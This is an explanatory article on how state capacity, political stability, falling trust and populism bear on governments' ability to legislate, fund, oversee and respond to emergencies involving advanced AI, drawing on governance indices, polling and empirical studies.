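# State capacity, political stability and the governance of advanced AI

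## What state capacity and stability are, and what governing AI asks of a state

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Political stability is the likelihood that a government and its constitutional order continue without disorderly change. Most proposals for governing advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors) assign work to governments. It is an open question how much that work depends on capable, stable governments, and what would happen to AI development if a major state collapsed.

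### Two kinds of state power

Much of the later writing on state capacity starts from the distinction between despotic and infrastructural power in *The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Mann (1984). Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's example of a ruler with the first but little of the second is the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded but struggles to reach people once they are out of her sight. Modern democracies are roughly the reverse. A prime minister cannot have a rival executed, but the state can tax wages before workers receive them, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

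A state can be weak or strong in either kind of power, which gives Mann four types:

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Ruling despotically does not give a state more infrastructural power. Mann suspected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some infrastructural power for despotic control, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. But a state with more infrastructural power can enforce more rules and so tends to make more of them. Mann expected this to raise the risk of despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups, even in democracies.

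The political scientists Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions* (2021), build their definition of state capacity on infrastructural power and leave despotic power out, because they think it belongs to the study of regimes. They then divide capacity into three dimensions:

- Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. An everyday example is the income tax that employers hand over each payday.
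- Coercive capacity is the ability to keep order, defend borders and make people comply with the law. Police officers who can carry out a court's eviction order in a remote province, and not just in the capital, are exercising it.
- Administrative capacity is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate business. A hygiene inspector who visits a restaurant, records what is wrong and comes back to check is a small case of it.

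The dimensions support one another. To tax people, a state needs records of who they are, officials who will not steal the money, and a way to deal with those who refuse to pay. But the size of a state's army is a poor indicator of the other dimensions. Research that Hanson and Sigman review found large militaries as often in states with low infrastructural capacity as in states with high capacity.

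A state's capacity also differs from what it chooses to do. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* points out that a state does not always use all its capacity, so researchers have to infer capacity from visible signs such as tax receipts. A country may lack an AI law because it cannot write and enforce one or because its leaders do not want one, and researchers cannot tell which from the missing law alone.

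### How the World Bank measures capacity and stability

Hanson and Sigman's estimates cover 1960 to 2015. For current comparisons, researchers often use the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024. Two of the six indicators matter most here. Government Effectiveness summarises perceptions of public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of the government's decisions. Political Stability summarises perceptions of how secure political power is and how likely someone is to challenge or change it by violent, coercive or unconstitutional means.

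The World Bank collects no new data for these scores. As Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain, the team combines 35 existing sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments. It first rescales each answer to run from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a four-point scale becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. It then averages the relevant questions within each source, so that a source with many questions gets no extra weight. Finally, a statistical model treats each source's figure, $y$, as a noisy reading of the country's true level of governance, $g$, which nobody can observe directly:

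$$y = \alpha + \beta(g + \varepsilon)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ correct for sources that mark generously or bunch their marks together, and $\varepsilon$ is error. The weight on source $k$ depends on the variance of its error, $\sigma_k^2$:

$$w_k = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2}{1 + \sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose a country has just two sources, with error variances of 0.5 and 1. Their weights are 2/4 and 1/4. The remaining quarter stays on the world average, so the model pulls countries with few or noisy sources towards the middle. The standard error in this example is 0.5, which gives a 90% margin of error of about ±0.8. That is large on a scale where most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. (The World Bank also publishes the scores on a 0–100 scale, whose end points are imaginary countries with the worst and best possible marks from every global source.)

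On Government Effectiveness, the United States scores 1.10, the United Kingdom 1.02 and China 0.68, according to HistorySaid's *G20* table, which republishes World Bank data under the year 2025. Somalia scores −1.82, according to the site's *Somalia, Fed. Rep* entry. On Political Stability in 2024, the UK scored 0.26 and the US −0.10, according to TheGlobalEconomy.com's *Political stability* ranking. That site's *Somalia* page lists a score of −2.26, and its *Vanuatu* page lists a world average of −0.07. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, therefore has an effective government by world standards but only about average political stability.

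### What capacity should not be confused with

Israel is the clearest current case of a capable but unstable state. It ranks 28th in the world for effectiveness and 189th for stability in HistorySaid's *OECD* tables. Costa Rica shows the opposite pattern, ranking 92nd for effectiveness and 8th for stability.

Regime type does not determine how effective a government is either. Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, ranks first for effectiveness in HistorySaid's *China* entry, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, ranks one place above Australia. China is 53rd and India, an electoral democracy, is 57th. BTI, the Bertelsmann Foundation's assessment of political and economic change, reports that China's leaders confined political reform to the administration, which improved governance without making the country more democratic.

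Legitimacy is the basis on which people can justify a government's authority and hold it to account. Apartheid South Africa had the capacity to classify its population by race and move millions of people by force, but it denied most of the population a vote. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence", and argues that governing digital systems takes both. Political trust, which is distinct from both, is people's belief that government institutions will act competently and in the public interest. Surveys have found it low for years in the United States, which ranks 31st for effectiveness.

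### What the indices miss

The scores are precise enough to distinguish Somalia from Britain, but they are much less useful for comparing countries with similar scores or following one country from year to year. For 2024, Jiang and colleagues could statistically separate only 55% of country pairs on Political Stability, and the gap between the UK and the US may well be noise. On a typical indicator, only about 7% of economies improved by more than the margin of error between 2004 and 2024, and about 6% declined by more than that margin. A government could lose much of a specialist agency's staff in a year without its score visibly changing.

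A country's score also depends a good deal on how it is measured. France's stability is −0.24 on TheGlobalEconomy.com and 0.43 on HistorySaid. The two sites probably draw on different editions of the indicators. One year's events do not explain the gap, because HistorySaid shows only a modest rise from the year before. Rival indices also rank countries differently. The 2026 Chandler Good Government Index ranks Germany 7th, the UK 21st and the US 26th, according to PR Newswire's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026). The World Bank's effectiveness measure, as HistorySaid reports it, ranks Germany 35th and the US ahead of the UK.

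Some of this is unavoidable when a measure relies on perceptions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions can reflect ideology, expectations or recent events. The World Bank also warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

National effectiveness scores describe a government as a whole, but capacity varies from one agency to the next. A country can have an excellent tax office and no government staff who can test an AI model. A national score is therefore weak evidence about the capacity of a specialist body such as the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

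### Three grades of breakdown

The Political Stability indicator mostly covers violence and unconstitutional change, but many of the disruptions that delay AI policy are milder. It helps to separate disruptions into three grades.

In a government breakdown, a cabinet falls, a parliament is suspended or public funding lapses, but the constitution remains in force. After its June 2010 election, Belgium took 541 days to swear in a new government. Caretaker ministers ran the country in the meantime, and held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council for part of that period.

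In a regime breakdown, the constitutional order fails. In September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and closed the congress. The officers who took over inherited working ministries, police and tax offices, so a regime can break down while most of the state's capacity survives.

A state collapses when its government loses effective control of territory, taxation or armed force. Somalia's central government fell in January 1991, and the country has had no effective state structure since, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies democracy. The northern regions of Somaliland and Puntland have been notably calmer and have built their own political institutions. Rebuilding a state is slow. BTI's report on Somalia describes how Puntland withdrew from the federation during a dispute over the constitution, and how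 the federal government tried to use the army to remove the president of another region, Jubaland.

Political collapse covers regime breakdown and state collapse. A fallen cabinet or a funding lapse does not count, however much legislation it delays.

### Four tasks that AI governance sets a state

Governing AI asks a state to do at least four things, and they draw on different dimensions of capacity.

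*Legislating* depends mainly on administrative capacity, because someone has to work out what the law should cover and keep it up to date. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes how US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times in a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. Laws that define advanced AI by the compute (computing power) used in training could become outdated in the same way. Legislating also requires a working legislature, so government breakdown can disrupt it.

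*Funding* research and public computing facilities depends on extractive capacity. It also takes some administrative capacity, since an agency has to choose projects and check results. The state must be stable enough that money promised now for a project's third year still arrives.

*Oversight* means learning what developers are doing, testing their systems and making them correct problems. The learning and testing are unusually technical administrative work. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. Making a developer correct a problem ultimately depends on the state's power to coerce, although a fine or a court order is nearly always enough.

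*Responding to emergencies* depends most directly on coercive capacity, and also on the administrative capacity to coordinate agencies quickly. Officials might have to order a company to shut down a model, secure a data centre or restore services after an AI-assisted cyberattack. Prior stability probably matters most for this task, because an emergency leaves little time to settle who is in charge.

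### The main positions

One view is that state capacity is a precondition for governing AI. McBride (2025) argues in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that countries will need strong and capable bureaucracies both to lead in AI and to manage the disruption it causes. Another view is that private or decentralised bodies, such as auditors, insurers, standards organisations and the developers themselves, can do much of the governing without the backing of a strong state. A third is that the strong state is itself the danger. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* warns that states can use infrastructural power for despotic ends, especially in wartime. The "narrow corridor" argument is related but more moderate, holding that liberty needs a strong state and a strong society in balance.

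A person can consistently believe both that governing AI takes a capable state and that such a state is dangerous, because a despotic government would want to inherit the same records, inspectors and powers of compulsion that make oversight work. The dispute with those who favour private governance is more direct and is about the four tasks. An auditor can test a model, and an insurer can refuse to cover a careless developer, but neither can levy a tax or lawfully compel an unwilling company to cooperate.

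## How falling trust, populism and weaker institutions are linked

A common account of how governments lose capacity combines several separate empirical claims, and researchers have much better evidence for some than for others. In this account, people stop trusting their government, so more of them vote for populists, meaning politicians of the left or right who set a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Once in office, the populists weaken the civil service, the regulators and the courts, and state capacity falls. If the account is right, surveys of political trust give early warning of how well a government will function some years later.

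### Trust in the US federal government

Pollsters have asked Americans since 1958 how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" fell from 73% in 1958 to 17% in September 2025, according to *Public Trust in Government*, a Pew Research Center compilation of polls (Bell, 2025).

Trust fell and recovered several times between those dates. It dropped from 77% in 1964 to about 25% by 1980, during the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and a run of economic trouble. It recovered to the mid-40s in the mid-1980s, fell to around 20% in 1994 and rose again as the economy grew in the late 1990s. One poll put it at 60% in the month after the September 11 attacks. The Iraq War and the financial crisis followed, and Bell's trend line has stayed under 30% since 2007.

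Most of the decline therefore happened about half a century ago. A Gallup poll in June 1994 put trust at 17%, the same as the figure for September 2025, and since about 2010 trust has stayed low more than it has fallen. This makes it hard to explain the populism of the past decade by a recent loss of trust.

Gallup words its questions differently and records more trust, but *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows for trust in the government's handling of domestic problems, its handling of international problems, and each of its three branches. Trust is at 33% for the executive branch and 28% for the legislature, according to Targeted News Service, which carried the opening of Gallup's release. The legislature's fall from 32% a year earlier could be chance, because Gallup interviewed only 1,000 adults and the margin of error is 4 points. Five simultaneous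 record lows are harder to attribute to chance, although the same 1,000 people answered all five questions.

The share of US adults who think the federal government is effective at improving people's lives has also fallen, from 51% in 2025 to 43%, according to *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

Most Americans still trust their local government (67%) and state government (55%), according to the September 2026 survey reported in *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026). Only 51% trusted the democratic judgment of the American people, the lowest share since Gallup began asking in 1974.

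### How trust follows party control

Much of the recent movement in US trust depends on who is president. These are selected readings from Bell's series, with people who lean towards a party counted as its supporters:

| Survey | President's party | Democrats who trust the government | Republicans who trust the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | Democratic | 80% | 73% |
| October 1972 | Republican | 48% | 62% |
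| February 2006 | Republican | 20% | 53% |
| January 2013 | Democratic | 37% | 15% |
| August 2020 | Republican | 12% | 28% |
| May 2024 | Democratic | 35% | 11% |
| September 2025 | Republican | 9% | 26% |

In 1964 nearly three quarters of Republicans trusted the government under a Democratic president, but sixty years later about one in nine did. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* averages trust across five federal branches and policy areas and compares this decade with the 1970s. Average trust fell by 6 points among supporters of the president's party, 26 points among independents and 35 points among supporters of the opposing party. Trust in the executive branch fell from 49% to 7% among supporters of the opposing party and rose from 75% to 87% among supporters of the president's party. Gallup concludes that trust has come to depend on which party governs.

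This dependence extends to trust in factual information from government agencies. AP-NORC (2026), a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 with the non-profit USAFacts. It asked whether people had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share who did rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The agencies publish the same figures for everybody, so a change in quality cannot easily explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

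Party explains only part of the mistrust. Independents became more mistrustful of government information under Biden and have not shifted under Trump, according to the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) report on the same poll. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike have little or no trust in federal information about vaccines. Among the public as a whole, the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation and the cost of living fell from 26% in 2024 to 18% in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that majorities now have little or no trust in what the government publishes about elections, foreign affairs or the environment.

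Distrust that reverses when a different party wins the White House is weak evidence of lasting hostility to institutions. It can still cause problems for an agency whose work depends on people believing its findings, because a different part of the public may lose confidence in the agency each time the presidency changes.

### Trust in other democracies

The United States is not typical. Political scientists pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, covering 1958 to 2019, and separated trust in representative institutions (parliaments, governments and parties) from trust in the institutions that implement policy (the civil service, the legal system and the police). They estimated that across the 89 countries that were democracies for most of the period, trust in parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019 and trust in government by about 7, while trust in the police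 rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5.

The researchers used three statistical methods, which gave the same direction for these changes but different sizes. One method gave a fall in trust in parliament of 18 points. Countries also varied considerably around the average. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including France, South Korea and the United States, and rose in only six, including Denmark, New Zealand and Switzerland. Most of the countries, taken individually, had no clear trend.

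People in many democracies thus seem to have lost confidence in elected politicians but not in the state as such. This is good for state capacity, at least in the short run, because capacity depends on the work of inspectors and tax officials. But the researchers were concerned that if citizens trust the police more and parliament less, they may not object much when a leader uses the police to get around parliament.

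### From distrust to populist votes

*A costly commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2024) offers an explanation of why distrust would favour populists. An ordinary candidate asks voters to delegate decisions to a politician who will look at the budget, listen to officials and then do whatever seems best. This requires trust, because voters cannot easily tell whether a promise went unfulfilled because the politician acted in bad faith or because circumstances changed. A populist instead makes an unconditional commitment, such as abolishing a particular tax whatever the state of the budget. Voters do not need to trust anyone to check whether the tax has been abolished.

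According to Bellodi and colleagues, economic and cultural shocks from globalisation and immigration damaged voters' trust in traditional representative democracy, and politicians responded by making more promises to act regardless of cost or expert advice. Automation may be another such shock. Their theory also predicts that leaders elected on these promises will face officials who object, and will want to remove them.

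The theory is plausible, but the measured relationship between trust and votes is small. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, screened 9,139 papers and combined 61 of them, which contained 329 estimates of how trust relates to some outcome. Devine converted each estimate to a partial correlation, $r$, which is the strength of the relationship after allowing for the other variables in the original model, and then applied a standard transformation:

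$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

When values are this small, $z$ and $r$ are practically the same. A positive value means that more trusting people do or support the thing in question more.

| Outcome | Average relationship with trust | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for challenger parties (those that reject the mainstream) | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.03 |
| Turning out to vote | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
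| Protests, boycotts and other informal participation | 0.01 | includes zero |
| Support for public spending | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Support for more generous immigration policy | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Pandemic behaviour and attitudes | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |

An example helps to show how small −0.05 is. Suppose half of voters trust the government and half do not, and challenger parties win 20% of the vote. For two yes-or-no variables, the gap between the groups is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations:

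$$0.05 \times \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.04$$

Challengers would then win 22% of distrusting voters and 18% of trusting ones. If trust fell by another 10 points, and if the whole relationship were causal, the challengers' total would rise by 0.4 points. That could decide a close election, but it could not account for a party that goes from the fringe to government within a few years. (Populists and challengers are not quite the same group. Devine notes earlier research in which the relationship is stronger for right-wing populist parties.)

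The relationship is also probably not entirely causal. About 77% of Devine's data came from observational surveys taken at a single moment, 17% from studies that followed the same people over time, and 6% from experiments. The estimates also shrink as researchers control for more variables, so part of the relationship probably reflects other differences between trusting and distrusting people.

How people vote can also affect their trust. Devine cites Hooghe and Dassonneville, who found that vote choice and trust influence each other. For example, someone might vote for a populist party because of its position on immigration, spend the next few years hearing from that party that parliament is corrupt, and come to believe it. But taking part in an election can also raise people's trust, though perhaps only among those whose side won, according to the handbook chapter *Trust and Elections*.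 The US figures fit this well, since Republicans' trust in agency information nearly doubled once their candidate was back in office.

Defenders of the trust-to-populism link can reasonably point to Bellodi and colleagues' theory, in which general distrust changes what politicians offer. A bold, simple promise may attract trusting voters as well as distrusting ones, so studies that compare individuals within one electorate would miss most of that effect. To detect it, researchers would need to compare whole countries or periods in which trust fell for unrelated reasons, but 96% of the observations in Devine's review are about individuals.

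### What distrust does without populists

Distrust can weaken a state even if no populist wins office. The largest association in Devine's review is from the pandemic, when people who trusted political institutions were more likely to follow public health rules and accept official information. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to taxes. People have less reason to pay in full if they doubt that others will pay too and that the government will spend the money on something worthwhile. The state then has to spend more on enforcement to raise the same revenue.

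Distrusting citizens are also somewhat less willing to support public spending and environmental policy. Some researchers think trust matters most for policies that require sacrifices now and bring benefits much later. Distrusting people do not oppose all regulation, however, and in low-trust countries they often want more of it. Distrusting citizens are slightly less likely to vote and no more likely to protest, which Devine takes as a sign that they tend to withdraw from politics instead of becoming more critical and active.

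Compliance also depends on whom people trust. Trust in a leader helps a government carry out a policy only if the leader backs that policy. In another meta-analysis, this one on the pandemic, Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues found that trust in President Trump, unlike trust in political institutions, had harmful effects on nearly every outcome they examined and was associated with more belief in conspiracy theories.

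### What populist leaders do to economies and institutions

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) is the broadest study of populists in power. It covers 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020, identified from about 1,500 leaders in 60 countries (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2024). Those countries account for more than 95% of world GDP, according to IDP's digest of the same name.

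Simply comparing growth under populists with growth under other leaders would be misleading, because countries often turn to populists when the economy is already doing badly. One of the study's methods, synthetic control, deals with part of this problem. For each country that elected a populist, it builds a weighted average of other countries whose economies had followed almost the same path until then. The gap between the two after the election is the estimated effect. After 15 years, GDP per person was 10% lower than in the comparison, or about 0.7 percentage points less growth each year.

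Funke and colleagues also report that institutions typically eroded under populist rule. This is their most important finding for state capacity, but it is weaker than the one about GDP because populist rule and institutional erosion could have the same cause. For example, worsening corruption might lead a country to elect a populist and also weaken its courts, whoever is in charge. Matching countries on past growth does not rule this out. GDP does not measure state capacity, although a government with a 10% smaller economy has less to tax.

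Bellodi and colleagues had a better way of separating cause from coincidence, at the price of studying much smaller governments. They collected more than 20 years of data on over 8,000 Italian municipalities and concentrated on close mayoral elections. A town where the populist candidate won by a handful of votes should be much like a town where the populist lost by a handful. If $m$ is the populist's margin of victory and $Y$ is some outcome, such as the share of officials with a degree, the effect is the jump in $Y$ at the point where the margin crosses zero:

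$$\tau = \lim_{m \downarrow 0} E[Y \mid m] - \lim_{m \uparrow 0} E[Y \mid m]$$

Towns that narrowly elected a populist later repaid less of their debt, and a larger share of their procurement contracts ran over budget. More of their top officials left, and the percentage of officials with degrees fell sharply. Bellodi and colleagues found that mayors had forced out the extra officials who left, as the theory of unconditional commitments predicts. An earlier summary from Bocconi University described the departures as voluntary. The difference matters for protecting a civil service, because legal protection against dismissal does little for people who resign in disgust. In either case, less educated officials took over the work. The university's summary also reports larger effects in smaller municipalities, where mayors have more freedom to act alone.

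These results are convincing about mayors, but it is less clear how far they apply to presidents. A national leader faces a constitutional court, a legislature and a press corps that a small-town mayor does not, but can also do far more damage, since a mayor cannot rewrite the electoral law. The method applies only to close races, so it does not show what happens where populists win easily.

Some of the disruption might follow any change of party, populist or not. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco studied this in Brazil in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022). They also used close mayoral elections, but compared towns where the governing party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly held on. After a change of party, the new administration replaced both managers and ordinary staff across several public services. Test scores in municipal schools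 were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores did not change in schools in the same places that the mayor did not control, so general local upheaval is unlikely to explain the drop.

In the Brazilian study, Akhtari and colleagues conclude that political turnover harms public services where the bureaucracy lacks protection from politics. Even an orderly election with no populist involved can reduce a government's capacity if the winner is free to replace public employees. This changes how one should read the Italian study, because the danger a populist poses to a government agency would then depend a good deal on how easily politicians can dismiss the agency's staff.

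### When distrust is warranted

Some political theorists regard populism as a way of correcting unresponsive institutions rather than as a malfunction. When the established parties agree about trade or immigration and a large part of the public disagrees with them, a populist may be the only candidate who will raise the subject. Bellodi and colleagues' own theory gives this view some support, because it is sensible for voters who cannot monitor politicians to ask for promises that are easy to check. Devine also suggests that votes for challenger parties may be a useful way to hold governments to account.

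The studies of populists in office do not really test this argument. Debt repayment and the education of officials measure prudence and expertise, but a town could knowingly prefer lower taxes today to faster repayment. Cost overruns are harder to defend, since voters presumably do not want to pay more for a road than the contract price. A study of whether populists make government more responsive would have to compare what they deliver with what voters wanted and had not been getting. The argument is weakest where populists damage courts or elections, because voters then lose the means of correcting the populists.

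High trust is not always a good sign either. Devine points out that surveys find high political trust in Russia, which is undemocratic and very corrupt. Some scholars therefore distinguish distrust, a settled belief that institutions are untrustworthy, from mistrust, in which people watch the government closely and change their minds as they learn more. Surveys almost never make this distinction, so a cynic and an attentive citizen can give the same answer.

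Most Americans believe they have grounds for distrust. In 2026, 89% told Gallup that corruption in government was widespread, up 10 points from the year before, according to Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026). The figure had stayed between 72% and 79% from 2010 to 2025. By contrast, the median across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, fell from 69% in 2009 to 59% in 2025, according to Gallup figures in Mediaite's *Whopping 9 in 10 Americans Believe There’s ‘Widespread Corruption’ Within US Government*.

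Party also affects these answers. Democrats account for most of the one-year rise, going from 76% to 91%. Partisans may be quicker to notice real misconduct by the other side, so this pattern does not prove them wrong, but perceptions alone cannot establish how corrupt a government is.

If much of the distrust is warranted, bad government is partly a cause of distrust as well as a result of it. This fits the American record, where trust fell during the Vietnam War, Watergate, the Iraq War and the financial crisis, all of which gave people reasons to think less of their government. A state that is distrusted for good reason would gain little from trying to persuade people to trust it. It would have to perform better, which is difficult if it has already lost capacity.

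### Which links hold up

The best-supported link is that populist leaders weaken bureaucracies, at least in local government, where the Italian study can separate the effect of electing a populist from the conditions that led to the election. The evidence that national populist leaders do the same is suggestive, but it rests on a few dozen cases, and many other factors could have both brought populists to power and weakened the bureaucracy.

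The link from falling trust to populist victories has the least support. Distrustful people are only slightly more likely to vote for challengers, voting also changes trust, and Americans' trust had already been low for decades before the recent populist wave. A survey showing low trust is therefore weak evidence that a state is about to lose capacity. Whether a new government is replacing experienced officials, and whether the law allows it to, is probably more informative.

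## Passing AI laws under populist pressure and unstable governments

Research on regulation in general has found that people who distrust their government tend to want more regulation. Many Americans who want AI rules likewise doubt that the federal government can write good ones. Whether their demand becomes law depends on how the legislature works and on what interrupts its work.

### Why distrustful people want more regulation

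*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries and found that countries where people trust one another less tend to regulate business more. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in both price controls and the number of steps needed to open a business legally, but only about a tenth of the variation in how rigid employment law is. The overall pattern disappears when only poor countries are compared.

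Their explanation is a model of a society in which a fraction $\alpha$ of people are civic and the rest are not. Anyone can start a business, whose output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A civic owner harms nobody. An uncivic owner pollutes, cheats or sells dangerous goods, at an expected cost to society of $e$, which is more than ½. If anyone may open a business, the net gain to society is

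$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} - (1-\alpha)e$$

If people vote to regulate instead, officials decide who may open. Officials come from the same population as everyone else. The civic ones follow the rule and refuse all applicants, because they cannot tell honest from dishonest. The uncivic ones sell permits, and the price that earns them most is ½. Only uncivic owners pay bribes, and only if their business will produce more than the bribe costs. The net gain is then

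$$R = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - e\right)$$

If $e$ is 1 and nobody is civic, unrestricted business gives a payoff of −0.5 and corrupt regulation gives −0.125. The corrupt system does less damage because the less productive half of would-be polluters cannot afford the bribe. A total ban would give 0, so people in this society would like even more regulation than they have, though this result requires $e$ to be above ¾. With $e$ at 1, voters prefer regulation whenever fewer than about 46% of people are civic. The situation also sustains itself, because where officials take bribes, parents gain by raising children who will take them too.

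This would explain why people in badly governed countries ask for more government. In surveys from the 1990s, 92% of Russians wanted the state to control wages by law, compared with at most a third of Swedes. In 28 post-communist countries in 2006, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, about twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted the government or the courts also tended to prefer planning.

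The evidence that distrust causes this demand is weaker. Aghion and colleagues had no clean natural experiment, because most things that change trust could also change regulation directly. They instead studied low-trust countries where communist governments gave up control of the economy. Support for government ownership of business rose there by about 35 percentage points between 1990 and 2000, as the model predicts. The rise remained after they controlled for unemployment, growth and inequality, but so much else changed in those countries that it is hard to be confident about the cause.

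### Whether the pattern holds for AI

Americans strongly want AI rules but have little confidence in the people who would make them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. About 8 in 10 consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and the rest are split almost evenly among those who trust the Democrats, those who trust the Republicans and those who trust both equally.

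*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters think their own party would handle it better. A schoolteacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders she was frustrated that Trump opposes regulating AI companies, and described people in Washington as "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves".

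The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of adult citizens in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that 67% of adults in February had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures are right, at least 32% of Americans (65 + 67 − 100) want more AI regulation but doubt that the government will do it well.

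Two popular opinions will always overlap, however. To test the model, researchers have to ask whether the people with less trust are the ones who want more regulation, and the two studies that did so disagree:

| | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | United States, 2023 | Seven countries, December 2025, 14,239 people |
| **Question** | Support for slowing AI or banning some of it | Whether AI requires regulation |
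| **People who trust the government** | Want more regulation | No clear difference |
| **People who trust AI or technology companies** | Want less regulation | No clear difference |
| **People who think AI is risky** | Want more regulation | Want more regulation |

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) supports the model on trust in companies but contradicts it on trust in government. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that neither kind of trust mattered much.

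Party may explain part of the difference. In 2023 a Democrat was president, so trust in government was more common among Democrats, who also tend to favour AI regulation. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, according to Pew. Democrats are now less confident than Republicans but keener on regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little, compared with 53% of Republicans. This pattern appears to fit Aghion and colleagues' model, but the reason could simply be that the party that favours regulation is out of office.

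Comparisons between countries are mixed too. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with a median of 55% across 25 countries and 22% in Greece. India is also one of the two countries where Lundgren and Tallberg found the least support for regulation, which fits the model. But Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between companies and government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look for alternatives to the state when it is poorly equipped, whereas in the model they turn to it anyway.

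Distrust of government does not seem to stop people from wanting AI rules, but there is little sign that it makes them want rules. Fear of AI is a better predictor of support for rules. A distrusted government therefore cannot easily blame public opinion for its lack of an AI law, though it may have more trouble getting people to comply with one.

### Data centres on the ballot

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in 41 local contests voted on measures affecting data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North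 Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

These places are not a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and a question is most likely to reach a local ballot where opponents have already organised. Polls suggest that opposition elsewhere is widespread but less lopsided. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, 21% supported one and 30% were neutral. A Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell found that in Ohio, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

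*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes these results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years. The votes were not mainly about advanced AI, and people who rejected a data centre for those reasons may have no opinion about how companies should test their models.

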